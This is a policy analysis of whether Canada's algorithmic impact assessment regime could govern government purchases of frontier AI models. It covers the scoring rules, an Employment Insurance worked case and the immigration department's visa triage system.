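# Whether public-sector algorithmic impact assessments could govern the purchase of frontier AI models

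## Impact assessments, government purchasing and frontier models

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review that an organisation carries out before it uses an automated system. The review must set out whom the system could harm, how badly, and what the organisation must do about it. Several governments require their own departments to do this before using software to help decide who gets a visa, a benefit or a permit. Canada has the longest-running national rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the Directive). The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal administration, issued the Directive, which has bound most federal departments since 2019.

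The same governments now buy frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. One such model can summarise a file, write computer code, translate a letter and answer a question about pension rules, and its developer did not build it for any one of those jobs. Departments mostly use these models as a service run by the vendor. Algorithmic impact assessments were developed for software with one job, and it is far from clear that they can govern the purchase of frontier models. An assessment governs a purchase only if its findings can change the terms, limit the uses or stop the deal.

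### From environmental law to a 35-minute questionnaire

Algorithmic impact assessments follow a pattern set by environmental law. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, experts assess a proposed development against set guidelines before it can go ahead, and campaigners have a formal venue for opposing it. Later regimes applied the idea to privacy, data protection, human rights and public finances. Watkins, Moss and colleagues compared these regimes with the environmental one in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) and found the same ten parts in all of them: a source of authority, often a statute; an actor who must give an account and a forum that can demand changes; an event that triggers the assessment; a time frame; a method; assessors; a working definition of "impact"; rules on public access to the documents; rules on public participation; and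 some form of redress for people who are harmed.

What a regime can do depends on how it arranges these parts. A company that commissions a human rights assessment hires the experts and then chooses what to change. Under the environmental law, a developer faces opponents inside an official procedure, which gives the public a stronger position. That process still has a mixed reputation. Serge Taylor, whose study Watkins and colleagues cite, found that it helped development projects along, although it was originally intended to balance competing interests. Watkins and colleagues also point out that an assessment does not reduce harm by itself. It provides information to someone else, who may or may not have the power to act on it.

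In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), which extended impact assessment to algorithms. The report proposed a framework for public agencies and likened it to environmental assessment. The framework was meant to help affected communities judge whether and where automated systems were acceptable.

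Canada's government was already working on an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), which Université Laval's account traces to a 2017 white paper on digital disruption. A consultation followed, mostly of experts, and the Treasury Board Secretariat wrote a paper on responsible AI in government. In March 2018 that paper became the basis of the AIA, a questionnaire. Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment to the Secretariat, explained the reasoning in *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, citing a May 2018 poll in which only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable to use AI to implement policies such as who can immigrate. The Secretariat chose an electronic survey over the usual long written report so that researchers and civil society could compare systems across departments, and it intended to make all results public.

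The drafters had two scoring methods and said they thought neither was optimal, so Corriveau proposed workshops at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference, where researchers could suggest questions, try other ways of scoring and run test cases. An early version of the assessment went online for anyone to try. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, it had around 57 questions and took around 35 minutes, and users' answers stayed on their own computers. The page for a later version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, links to the project's code repository.

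The AIA became mandatory when the Directive took effect in April 2019. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, and the score determines a system's impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines what the department must do. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments after five years, nearly half of them for the immigration department, and noted that departments have no duty to work with the Secretariat's AIA team. Borthwick (2021), in *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, saw early signs of a compliance problem less than two years after the Directive took effect.

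The questions in Corriveau's outline show that the drafters had in mind a system built for one programme. They cover whether the system prioritises files or makes decisions from end to end, whether the programme is a social benefit, a licence or a food safety check, and whether the decisions rest on objective criteria or leave room for discretion. A manager who is automating one step of one programme can answer them in half an hour, but someone who has bought chat software for 5,000 colleagues either cannot answer them or would have to give a different answer for each use.

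### Where an assessment could enter a purchase

Purchasing rules differ between countries, but governments generally buy software in five stages. A department defines a need and finds the money. It then puts out a tender (an invitation to vendors to bid) or picks from suppliers that a central buyer has already approved. The contract sets the price, service level, data handling and what the buyer may inspect. In deployment, staff connect the product to their own systems and start using it. At the end of the term, the department renews, renegotiates or leaves.

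An assessment could take place at any of these points and would serve a different purpose at each. While the department is still defining its need, it can drop the idea with almost no loss. In a tender, it can require every bidder to supply evidence that assessors will want later, such as test results, and use it to compare bids. In the contract, it can turn findings into duties and secure an audit right, which is a right to inspect and test the system or have others do so. Shortly before launch, assessors can examine the product as staff will use it, with the department's own data and settings. At renewal, they can assess it again using a record of real use.

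A buyer has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract but knows the most about the product long afterwards. Watkins and colleagues describe the same trade-off for impact assessments in general, where a review before launch can still change the design but the effects that are hardest to predict appear only once people are using the system. The Directive sets its deadline at launch. A department that waits until then has usually signed already, and if the AIA shows that it needs access the contract does not grant, it has to ask the vendor, which can refuse.

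Canadian guidance does encourage departments to assess AI earlier. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) advises them to study the Directive before adopting AI and to ask their data, privacy, security and legal teams which assessments they need. This advice also covers ready-made products, and hosted software must meet any requirements for security, privacy and data sovereignty. However, most of the guide is advisory, and it doesn't tie any of these checks to a particular stage of a purchase. It also encourages departments that lack skilled staff to experiment, with risk in mind, using free and low-cost tools such as online generative AI, and officials who use a free chatbot do so without a tender or a contract that a lawyer has reviewed.

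### How frontier models reach departments

The simplest paid route is a general staff licence, which leaves staff to find their own uses for the model. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada, which runs federal environmental assessments, is rolling out ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, under its plan for 2026–27. The same plan includes Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into office software. A department can get a model this way as an added feature of programs it already pays for, perhaps without a new tender. Arts Incubator, a website that summarised the plan, gives no price or number of users for either product, but reports that the agency expects lower licensing costs, less overtime and fewer temporary contracts.

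In larger, central framework deals, one purchasing body negotiates terms and individual agencies then order under them. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed with OpenAI that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency. That price does not reflect how many people will use the product or for what, so a rule that reserved close scrutiny for expensive purchases would not cover this one.

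Some governments start by signing a memorandum of understanding, or statement of intent, with a developer. Britain signed one with OpenAI in July 2025 that covers the use of OpenAI's models in public services. It is not legally binding and includes no purchase. Such a memorandum can still shape which pilots a government runs and which products its officials know by the time a tender opens.

Defence ministries buy separately and spend more. In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The department's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses has since gone to court.

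Canada has committed a large sum to government technology, but it is unclear how much of it will buy AI. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, described $1 billion in the November 2026 budget as money for adopting AI in departments and services, while the government is cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, described what appears to be the same $1 billion as a Government Transformation Fund to speed up IT projects, and found no detail on which projects. Another $21.8 million will pay for fellowships that bring in outside experts. Osborne's reading is safer, and the $1 billion is best taken as an upper limit on what the fund could spend on AI, since some of it may go to ordinary systems.

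It is clearer who will do the buying. In September 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada announced Digital Transformation Canada, a new organisation that takes in the federal IT department and selected functions from the procurement department and the Treasury Board Secretariat, which wrote the Directive. Its priorities include spreading shared products across government and using federal purchasing power to help Canadian AI companies grow. Shared products complicate impact assessment because the department that uses a product on the public may no longer be the body that signs the contract.

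Announced funding does not always lead to purchases. The Logic, a business news outlet, reported that Ottawa's purchases from firms such as the AI developer Cohere had been small and made as part of pilots or tests. In February 2024, the government had gutted an earlier programme for buying from innovative companies after departments repeatedly failed to spend the required amounts.

### Many uses, run by the vendor, and changing

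Three features set these purchases apart from the software the AIA's drafters had in mind. The first is the number of uses. According to Arts Incubator, the Impact Assessment Agency plans to use its AI tools to transcribe meetings, write custom code, analyse large volumes of public feedback, handle routine tasks in funding programmes, look for patterns in environmental and health data, and put technical findings into plain language. A bad meeting transcript is a nuisance, but a summary of public feedback that omits one community's objections could affect what the agency concludes about a project, even though the software doesn't make the decision.

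The vendor also usually runs the model, so a department sends its text to the vendor's systems and receives an answer. The department does not hold the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it normally knows only what the vendor chooses to disclose about the training data. One exception is CANChat, a chat tool for public servants that Canada's federal IT department hosts on government-accredited infrastructure. Hosting of this kind gives a government much more control over its data, but does not by itself explain how the underlying model came to behave as it does.

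A hosted model can also change after purchase, whereas an environmental assessor can assume that a dam will stay roughly as designed. During the contract, the vendor can retrain the model, replace it with a successor, alter its safety filters or connect it to new tools, and the buyer may notice only that the answers look different.

Watkins and colleagues warned of all three problems in ordinary decision software in 2021. Credit scores, which lenders developed for their own purposes, had spread to housing applications and insurance premiums. Systems contained parts from several companies, and it was unclear which company was responsible for what. Systems were also updated so often that they were hard to assess. Frontier models make each of these problems worse. Credit scores acquired their extra uses one at a time, so a regulator could in principle have examined each as it appeared, but a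 staff-wide chat licence brings dozens of uses on the first day, and the buyer may never list them.

### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on assessments anyway has an obvious appeal. The rules and forms already exist, and officials have some practice with them. Spelled out, the argument is that algorithmic impact assessments could govern government purchases of frontier models if five things hold:

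1. The purchase triggers an assessment.
2. The risk level tracks the risk.
3. Outside reviewers can check the system.
4. The government can obtain access and enforce its terms.
5. The assessment stays true after purchase.

Everything else depends on whether a purchase triggers an assessment. The Directive centres on administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, and a licence for drafting and summarising may never count as part of one. Canada also has a public AI register, which Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) offers as evidence of transparency, but listing a system in the register does not assess it.

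The risk level determines a department's duties. If the questionnaire assigns a low level to a use that can do serious damage, the department can meet every requirement and still do too little. Part of the difficulty is that the AIA is a use assessment, which covers one application in one programme. Model evaluation tests the model itself, regardless of its planned use, including how often it invents facts and how easily a user can get it to ignore its instructions. A department without a laboratory to run such tests has little way of finding this out from a questionnaire.

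Outside review is the main protection against a department assessing its own system too leniently, but it depends heavily on access. Even qualified experts can say little about a system they may not test, and their right to test it depends on the contract. Enforcing that right takes bargaining power as well as good wording, and a department that cannot do without the service has little. An update can then invalidate both the review and the department's assessment, because the model in use may no longer be the one they covered.

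Any of the five premises can fail in law, because no rule covers the case, or in practice, because departments do not follow the rule or vendors do not cooperate. A premise can also hold for one purchase and fail for another. The premises are most likely to hold when a benefits office builds a model into a single step of its claims process, because this closely resembles the projects the AIA's drafters expected. They are least likely to hold for a general chat licence that a central body bought for a dollar.

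## How Canada's assessment turns answers into obligations

The AIA turns a department's answers about a project into points, the points into an impact level, and the level into a list of duties. Anyone can redo the arithmetic from the published rules, but the answers are harder to check because they come from the department that wants to launch the system.

### Who answers the questions, and when

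The assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the system is responsible for the AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the instructions for the questionnaire, recommends that a mixed team complete it, with members who know the clients, the business process, the data and the system's design. The team should also consult the department's lawyers and its specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for examining how a measure affects different groups. Privacy officials review the result before publication.

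The team fills in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, to learn which duties to plan for, and again shortly before launch, to check that the answers describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the Open Government Portal in English and French. Many questions change tense between the two versions, from "will you test" to "have you tested". After launch, officials must review the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases or are rated level III or IV.

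This timetable suits software that a department builds. A department that buys a finished product may have little or no design phase, or may start configuring the product only after signing the contract. The Secretariat wants the legal consultation to begin earlier, before procurement, and to consider whether trade secrets or licence terms would limit the department's ability to test the product.

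No outsider has to verify the answers before the score takes effect. The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the tool, oversees compliance and helps departments that ask. Departments should have supporting documents ready in case someone requests them.

### 106 questions in eight areas

The current questionnaire, on a page dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in an earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the immigration department's visa triage system, also counted 65 and 41 in that system's published AIA.

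| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, clients served, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed and configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Secrecy, explainability, learning during use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision, such as immigration or benefits |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Degree of automation, reversibility, effects on people |
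| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, sources, security classification |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Who was consulted, inside and outside government |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

Data and impact together account for 107 of the 169 risk points. The nine questions about the algorithm can add at most 15 points, or 9% of the total, and a project with the maximum score for both its algorithm and its system would reach only 19%. A secret, unexplainable model that keeps learning would stay at level I on those answers alone. The level depends mainly on what the department does with the software and which data it feeds in, as one would expect from an assessment of how software is used.

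The team chooses most answers from a fixed list. For effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, it picks one of four grades from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". *Is This Not Enough?* found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the visa system's AIA asked for a long explanation, which left little room to describe how the system worked in practice or whom it affected.

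The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the questions in fuller wording, with a "describe why" field after most of the impact ratings. The team must also state whether a non-government third party developed the system, whether it is a commercial off-the-shelf product, and who customised it. One question asks whether the model is "discriminative" or "generative". Its examples of a generative model are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two statistical methods much older than chatbots, so a team that had bought a frontier model would give the same answer as one using a simple spam classifier.

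### From points to a level

The points from the six risk areas add up to the raw impact score, R, and those from the two mitigation areas to the mitigation score, M. The tool then calculates a current score, S:

- If M is below 80% of its maximum, S = R.
- If M is 80% of its maximum or more, S = 0.85 × R.

The score percentage is S as a percentage of the highest possible raw score, which is 169 on the current questionnaire. A score of 0–25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III and 76–100% is level IV. In points, level II starts at about 44, level III at about 86 and level IV at about 128. The Secretariat gives no rounding rule for scores that fall between two bands, such as 43 points (25.4%).

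The 15% discount requires 80% of the 77 mitigation points, or 61.6, so a project with 62 points gets the full discount and one with 61 gets none. A project with a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum, is at level III. With 62 mitigation points, its current score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and it drops to level II. It then avoids the level III requirements that a human make the final decision and that the head of the department approve the system. A project with a raw score as high as 149 can drop from level IV to level III in the same way and avoid the need for Treasury Board approval.

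Rewarding precautions makes some sense, but a good audit trail and a completed privacy assessment do not make a wrong refusal less harmful to the person refused. The discount nonetheless lets a department substitute them for a human decision-maker. Carrying out the duties that come with a level does not earn a second reduction, and only a new AIA with updated information can change the level.

Under the assessment's rules, a team that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that ignorance lowers the risk score. The 2025 wording adds an "unsure" option, with a field for explaining the doubt, to the questions on whether the training data represent the clients and whether the data contain biases,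 but it gives no point values. A department that rents a frontier model will rarely know much about the training data, so the points attached to "unsure" could significantly affect its score.

### A worked case: the Employment Insurance workload tool

Employment Insurance pays benefits to people who have lost work or income. When new information arrives about a claim, officials recalculate the benefit, which has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013. The number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model intended to reduce the backlog. The model, a random forest that combines the predictions of many decision trees, predicts whether recalculating a terminated or dormant claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the items in the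 "no change" group and have officers concentrate on the rest.

The project received a raw impact score of 30:

| Source of points | Points |
|---|---|
| Consequence of not deploying the system | 2 |
| Type of decision (social assistance) | 1 |
| Partial automation | 2 |
| Reversible, brief effects | 2 |
| Five ratings of "little to no impact" | 5 |
| Data questions | 18 |
| **Total** | **30** |

Twelve of the 18 points for data came from three answers worth four points each: the system uses personal information, draws on several sources and connects to other IT systems. The team answered no to the questions about vulnerable clients, high stakes, secrecy and difficulty of explanation, so those questions added no points.

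The mitigation score of 29 was too low for a discount, so the current score stayed at 30 and the system was rated level I. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, 0.10.0, which may have had different maximum scores. Out of today's maximum of 169 points, a score of 30 would be 18%, which is also level I and about 14 points short of level II, but the newer questions could well have produced a different score.

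The arithmetic is correct, but several of the answers could be challenged. The department's worst case is a claimant who is owed more money but whose file the model places in the "no change" group. The team nonetheless rated the effect on economic interests as little to none, and it did not consider people on unemployment benefits particularly vulnerable. It supported the economic rating by reporting that the model identifies claims with no change 90% of the time. That figure does not show how often the model misses someone who is underpaid.

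Other answers suggest haste. The team pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those explaining why effects on rights and equality would be small. It also took four risk points for connecting to other IT systems, then claimed one mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

As safeguards, agents manually check random claims in the "no change" group, and an officer recalculates a claim if the client enquires about it. But the results for level I list no duty to notify clients, and clients who do not know that a model has closed their recalculation have little reason to enquire. The results also list no requirement for peer review, Gender-based Analysis Plus, staff training or approval to operate.

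### What each level requires

The table gives the duties in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in April 2023. The last column shows the changes proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat's draft for the most recent review. A deputy head is the most senior official in a department.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change proposed in November 2024 |
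|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts | Reviewers also examine the AIA and supporting documents |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice, plus published documentation on the system | As level III | Notice at level I too |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II | More detail, including how officers used the output |
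| Human makes the final decision | Not required | Not required | Required | Required | At levels I and II, humans take part in quality checks and can override the system |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | Role-based training at every level, recurring at III and IV |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board | Assistant deputy minister at levels I and II |

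Obligations increase most between level II and level III. Below level III, a department can let software refuse someone a benefit without human involvement, provided that it gives notice and explains the refusal. The Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that peer review starts at level II, so a system that scores just below that level is exempt from any outside examination. Under the 2023 text, a department could also meet the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, but the 2024 draft dropped that option.

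Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, a department must set up tests for unintended bias in the data and the model. It must also monitor outcomes, check that its data are accurate and current, consult its lawyers, offer whatever recourse exists and publish information on how well the system works. At Level I, the department checks its own compliance with most of these duties.

For frontier models, testing the underlying model is probably the most demanding duty on that list. A department can run its own cases through a hosted model and compare the results for different groups. It can do much less to examine the training data, which the 2024 draft would have explicitly included in the data quality duty.

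### Four reviews

When the Directive took effect in 2019, it was due for review every six months, and the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) still set that interval. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists only four reviews between 2020 and 2025.

The 2020–21 review strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance and clarified some requirements. The 2021–22 review produced guidelines for interpreting the rules.

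The third review, of 2022–23, led to much larger changes. The Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists 12 recommendations, including extending bias tests from data to models and making clear that the Directive covers assessments that feed into a decision. The government's chief information officer announced in *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) that the new text took effect on 25 April 2023. It extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring, performance management and employee security screening. Departments now had to publish both the AIA and the peer review findings, in full or in summary, before launch. The AIA gained questions on the reasons for automation and on effects on people with disabilities. Reviews would now take place every two years. New systems had six months to meet the new requirements and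 existing ones had a year.

The fourth review began in summer 2024. According to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page for officials, consultation ran until 8 January 2025 and publication of the amendments was planned for late spring. The amendments followed in June. One aim was to find out whether departments were complying. The Secretariat proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each AIA and a summary of how the system meets the Directive. The summary would go to the Secretariat before launch, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. It also proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and staff overrides of the system, and use those records to correct faults. The Secretariat suggested a list of unacceptable uses, such as emotion recognition and predicting crime from profiling alone, but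 planned to put it in a separate directive.

The Secretariat's 2026 tool page shows that at least some of these proposals became rules. It refers to a duty to approve the AIA as well as review and update it, and it cites the draft's subsection number for publication on the Open Government Portal. It also cites a reporting requirement in subsection 6.5.2. The 2023 text had no such subsection, and the draft used that number for the compliance summary, so the summary was very probably kept. The clause on access to proprietary software also kept its draft number. The page's description of the questionnaire, which mentions equity-denied groups and the risk that someone exploits the system, matches the spring 2025 wording.

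However, the final text differs from the draft. Gender-based Analysis Plus moved from subsection 6.3.7 in the draft to 6.3.8 on the tool page, and legal consultation moved from 6.3.10 to 6.3.12, so the government must have added or split at least two clauses in that part of the Directive. The draft is therefore weak evidence for any detail that no later document confirms, including the new duties for level I in the table above.

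The proposal to cover Agents of Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, may have been adopted. The 2023 text excluded them by name. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated 24 June 2025, the directive covers about 97 institutions. The guide gives the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada Hub as examples of institutions excluded by their own statutes, and does not include the Agents of Parliament among them. This suggests, but does not prove, that the old exclusion has been removed.

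The reported compliance deadline of 24 June 2026 is uncertain. It appears in AI Today's *Hill Times*, an aggregator's summary of an analysis in that Ottawa newspaper, which described it as an imminent test of enforcement. The date is plausible because it falls exactly one year after the date on the scope guide, and existing systems had a year to adapt in 2023. But a second-hand summary is weak evidence for a legal deadline. According to the same summary, hundreds of systems still needed an AIA, though it gave no count. If that is right, the 22 assessments that Kaye found after the Directive's first five years covered only a small part of what the rules required.

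### Who can punish a department

Section 7 of the 2023 text allows the Treasury Board to take any measure it considers appropriate in response to non-compliance, as long as the Financial Administration Act permits it. The section sets no fixed penalties and refers readers to a general compliance framework, which has one appendix on consequences for institutions and another on consequences for individuals.

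The power to punish therefore belongs to the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Secretariat oversees and advises, and even under the 2024 draft the chief information officer would only monitor departments and recommend actions to them. At level IV this is awkward, because the Board would have to decide whether to penalise a department for a system the Board itself had approved.

The draft deleted section 7. The Secretariat's reason was that the section duplicated the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy under which the Directive operates, and that the other directives under that policy have no such section. If so, the deletion would leave the Treasury Board's powers intact, but a programme manager who read only the Directive would no longer find any mention of penalties.

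The Directive's legal force is also limited. In *Directive*, a French-language legal article that uses the Canadian rules as its example, Mabkhout argues that such instruments guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding. The Directive can still bind departments as an instruction from the centre of government. But its duties fall on officials, and a vendor has to cooperate with an assessment only if its contract or some other law requires it.

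A department can also ask to be excused from a requirement. According to the scope guide, it must identify the requirement it cannot meet and explain why. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request, which then goes to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a body that examines federal technology projects. If a vendor refused to let reviewers test a model, the department could request an exception so that it could keep the product.

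## Canada's visa triage system under assessment

The federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has published more AIAs than any other federal body. One covers the software that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. The software is about as favourable a test of the AIA as a real system can offer, because it has one job in one programme and the department's own data scientists built its models. According to IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023), a written reply to a member of Parliament, the department had no contracts for AI or automated decision services that fell under the Directive. Vendor secrecy therefore cannot explain anything the assessment missed.

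### How the triage works

Applicants for a visitor visa must pass checks on eligibility, which includes whether they are likely to leave Canada at the end of their stay, and admissibility, which covers security and criminal records. The software assesses only eligibility, which it can approve but not refuse.

Canada's visa triage system sorts applications by complexity. It can automatically approve eligibility for routine applications, including some from people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past 10 years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications in full, and the system distributes these files among them by complexity. It never refuses an application or recommends a refusal.

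IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reported an 87% gain in speed for the eligibility step on simple files. The figure does not show how much sooner the average applicant gets an answer. To check the software, IRCC has officers fully review a share of the files selected for automatic approval.

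The "if-then" rules for sorting visitor visa applications come partly from patterns that AI models find in officers' past decisions. Senior managers approved the plan to generate rules this way in 2017, as the number of applications was growing, according to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Lawyers check the rules against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy staff check them against federal guidance, and migration officers also review them, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. IRCC keeps the rules secret, which it says helps to prevent fraud. In November 2024, the department told Parliament that its tools do not learn or adjust on their own, in an answer reproduced on openparliament.ca (2024).

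IRCC began in 2018 with a pilot for online applications from China (IRCC, *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*) and added India the same year. In January 2022 it updated both models and introduced a third for the rest of the world, an expansion it announced on 24 January (IRCC 2022). The department spent about $15 million on advanced analytics of all kinds in the five years to 2022, mostly for salaries, hardware and database software. It has since used this type of automation on more than 7 million applications across several programmes.

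The restriction to approvals appears to be IRCC's own policy. In a February 2026 briefing note for the immigration minister, posted on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's open-government site, the department cites section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which lets automated systems make a decision or determination. A future minister could therefore probably allow automatic refusals without new legislation, though the change would need a new AIA.

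### Seven assessments, all at level II

The Open Government Portal lists the visa triage AIA as released on 21 January 2022, three days before IRCC announced the worldwide expansion and roughly four years after the pilot began. The system was rated level II (moderate impact), which requires an outside peer review and a notice to clients.

IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as little to none, reasoning that the software only triages, automates only approvals and follows the immigration rules. It also answered that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret or explain. It reported consulting academics, immigration lawyers and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, and it listed bias tests, audit trails and logs of changes and overrides. But it repeatedly noted that the supporting documents were not public, so readers cannot check whether these safeguards work. *Is This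 Not Enough?* points out that the AIA also gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the models use, how IRCC defines the complexity tiers, or how a tier affects what happens to a file.

One safeguard keeps officers from seeing the triage rules or the software's analysis of a file, presumably to avoid influencing their judgement. Officers can still tell whether the software approved eligibility, so IRCC trains them not to treat a missing approval as a reason to refuse.

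By December 2023 IRCC had published seven AIAs, all at level II:

| System | AIA published | Uses AI, according to IRCC | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses and partners in Canada | August 2021 | Yes | Approve eligibility in routine cases |
| Visitor visas from abroad | January 2022 | Yes | Sort files and approve eligibility in routine cases |
| Visitor records, for visitors already in Canada | October 2022 | Yes | Sort files and approve eligibility in routine cases |
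| Privately sponsored refugees | December 2022 | No | Sort files and approve the sponsor's part in routine cases |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | December 2022 | Yes | Find fraud patterns and pick out files for verification |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | January 2023 | No | Give some applicants final approval |
| Work permits in Canada | September 2023 | No | Sort files and approve eligibility in routine cases |

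These seven systems all received Level II, but they differ greatly in what they can do. The Ukraine system could let someone into the country without an officer's decision. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool can only bring an applicant more scrutiny, though IRCC does not pass its results directly to the officer who decides. Level II may be defensible for each system, since none can refuse anyone, but the shared score does not help anyone decide which system needs the closest watch.

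IRCC launched its tool for spouses in Canada in spring 2021 and published the AIA that August. It launched two similar tools for spouses abroad in May 2024 and published the AIA the same month. For work permits under International Experience Canada, a travel and work programme, it published the peer review and the Gender-based Analysis Plus as well as the AIA.

Several IRCC tools have no AIA. The electronic travel authorization can give final approval to some travellers, but IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists it as exempt because IRCC developed it before AIAs existed. IRCC also considers an AIA unnecessary for tools that only assign files to officers, including those for study permits and seasonal farm workers. The visitor visa triage tool needed one because it also approves eligibility.

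### The National Research Council's review

IRCC published the AIA with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, which examined how IRCC built and tested the models. The reviewers identified the technique as a decision tree, a series of simple questions about an application, where each answer leads to another question or to a result. Anyone with access to the tree can follow the path an application took and write it out as an if-then rule. The reviewers praised this transparency and called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear".

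Refusals made up a relatively small share of past cases, so a model that predicted approval for everybody would have been right most of the time but useless. One remedy is under-sampling, which leaves out some of the common cases during training so that the model has to learn what distinguishes the rare ones. The reviewers looked at how IRCC used this method and how it held back data for testing. They found the statistics software, SPSS, stable but inflexible. They endorsed retraining the models every three months and advised IRCC to monitor the settings used each time.

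The reviewers recommended trying more complex models, such as neural networks and random forests, the type that Employment and Social Development Canada later used for its Employment Insurance tool. IRCC replied that it would keep decision trees because they were easier to explain. This is probably the clearest example in the record of accountability affecting the design of a Canadian system, although little of this can be attributed to the AIA. IRCC had built the trees by 2018, before the Directive took effect. The Directive's emphasis on explanation may have given IRCC a reason to keep them, but IRCC had helped the Treasury Board Secretariat develop the Directive and may have favoured explainable models anyway.

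IRCC could make that choice, weighing a possible gain in accuracy against a loss in explainability, because it builds its own models. A department that buys a frontier model has no comparable way to simplify it.

The review's date is a bigger weakness than anything in its content. The Government of Canada acknowledges on the assessment's page that the review does not cover everything the Directive requires. The review also cannot have covered the model for the rest of the world, which IRCC introduced in 2022, or that year's updates to the models for China and India. If IRCC kept to the three-month cycle, it retrained its models about 12 times between January 2022 and January 2025, when it last changed the portal's record of the AIA. Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, separately reviewed IRCC's visitor record tool, and the Government of Canada published the department's summary.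 In both cases one part of the federal government reviewed another.

### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Outside researchers were studying the pilot before IRCC published its AIA. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), on the newcomer settlement website km4s.ca, summarises an appraisal of the safeguards, including the role of human officers. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), by a University of Toronto team, compares the official documents with what applicants wrote online.

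The researchers first coded the AIA and the National Research Council's review by hand, using a framework that divides public-sector algorithms into bureaucratic process, human discretion and algorithmic decision-making. They then collected 3,227 posts, dated from June 2021 to September 2025, from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters. Only three clusters dealt specifically with visitor visas: one on refusals, one on waiting times, and one on when and how to apply. The team closely read the posts in these three clusters, which numbered roughly 160, or about 5% of the total.

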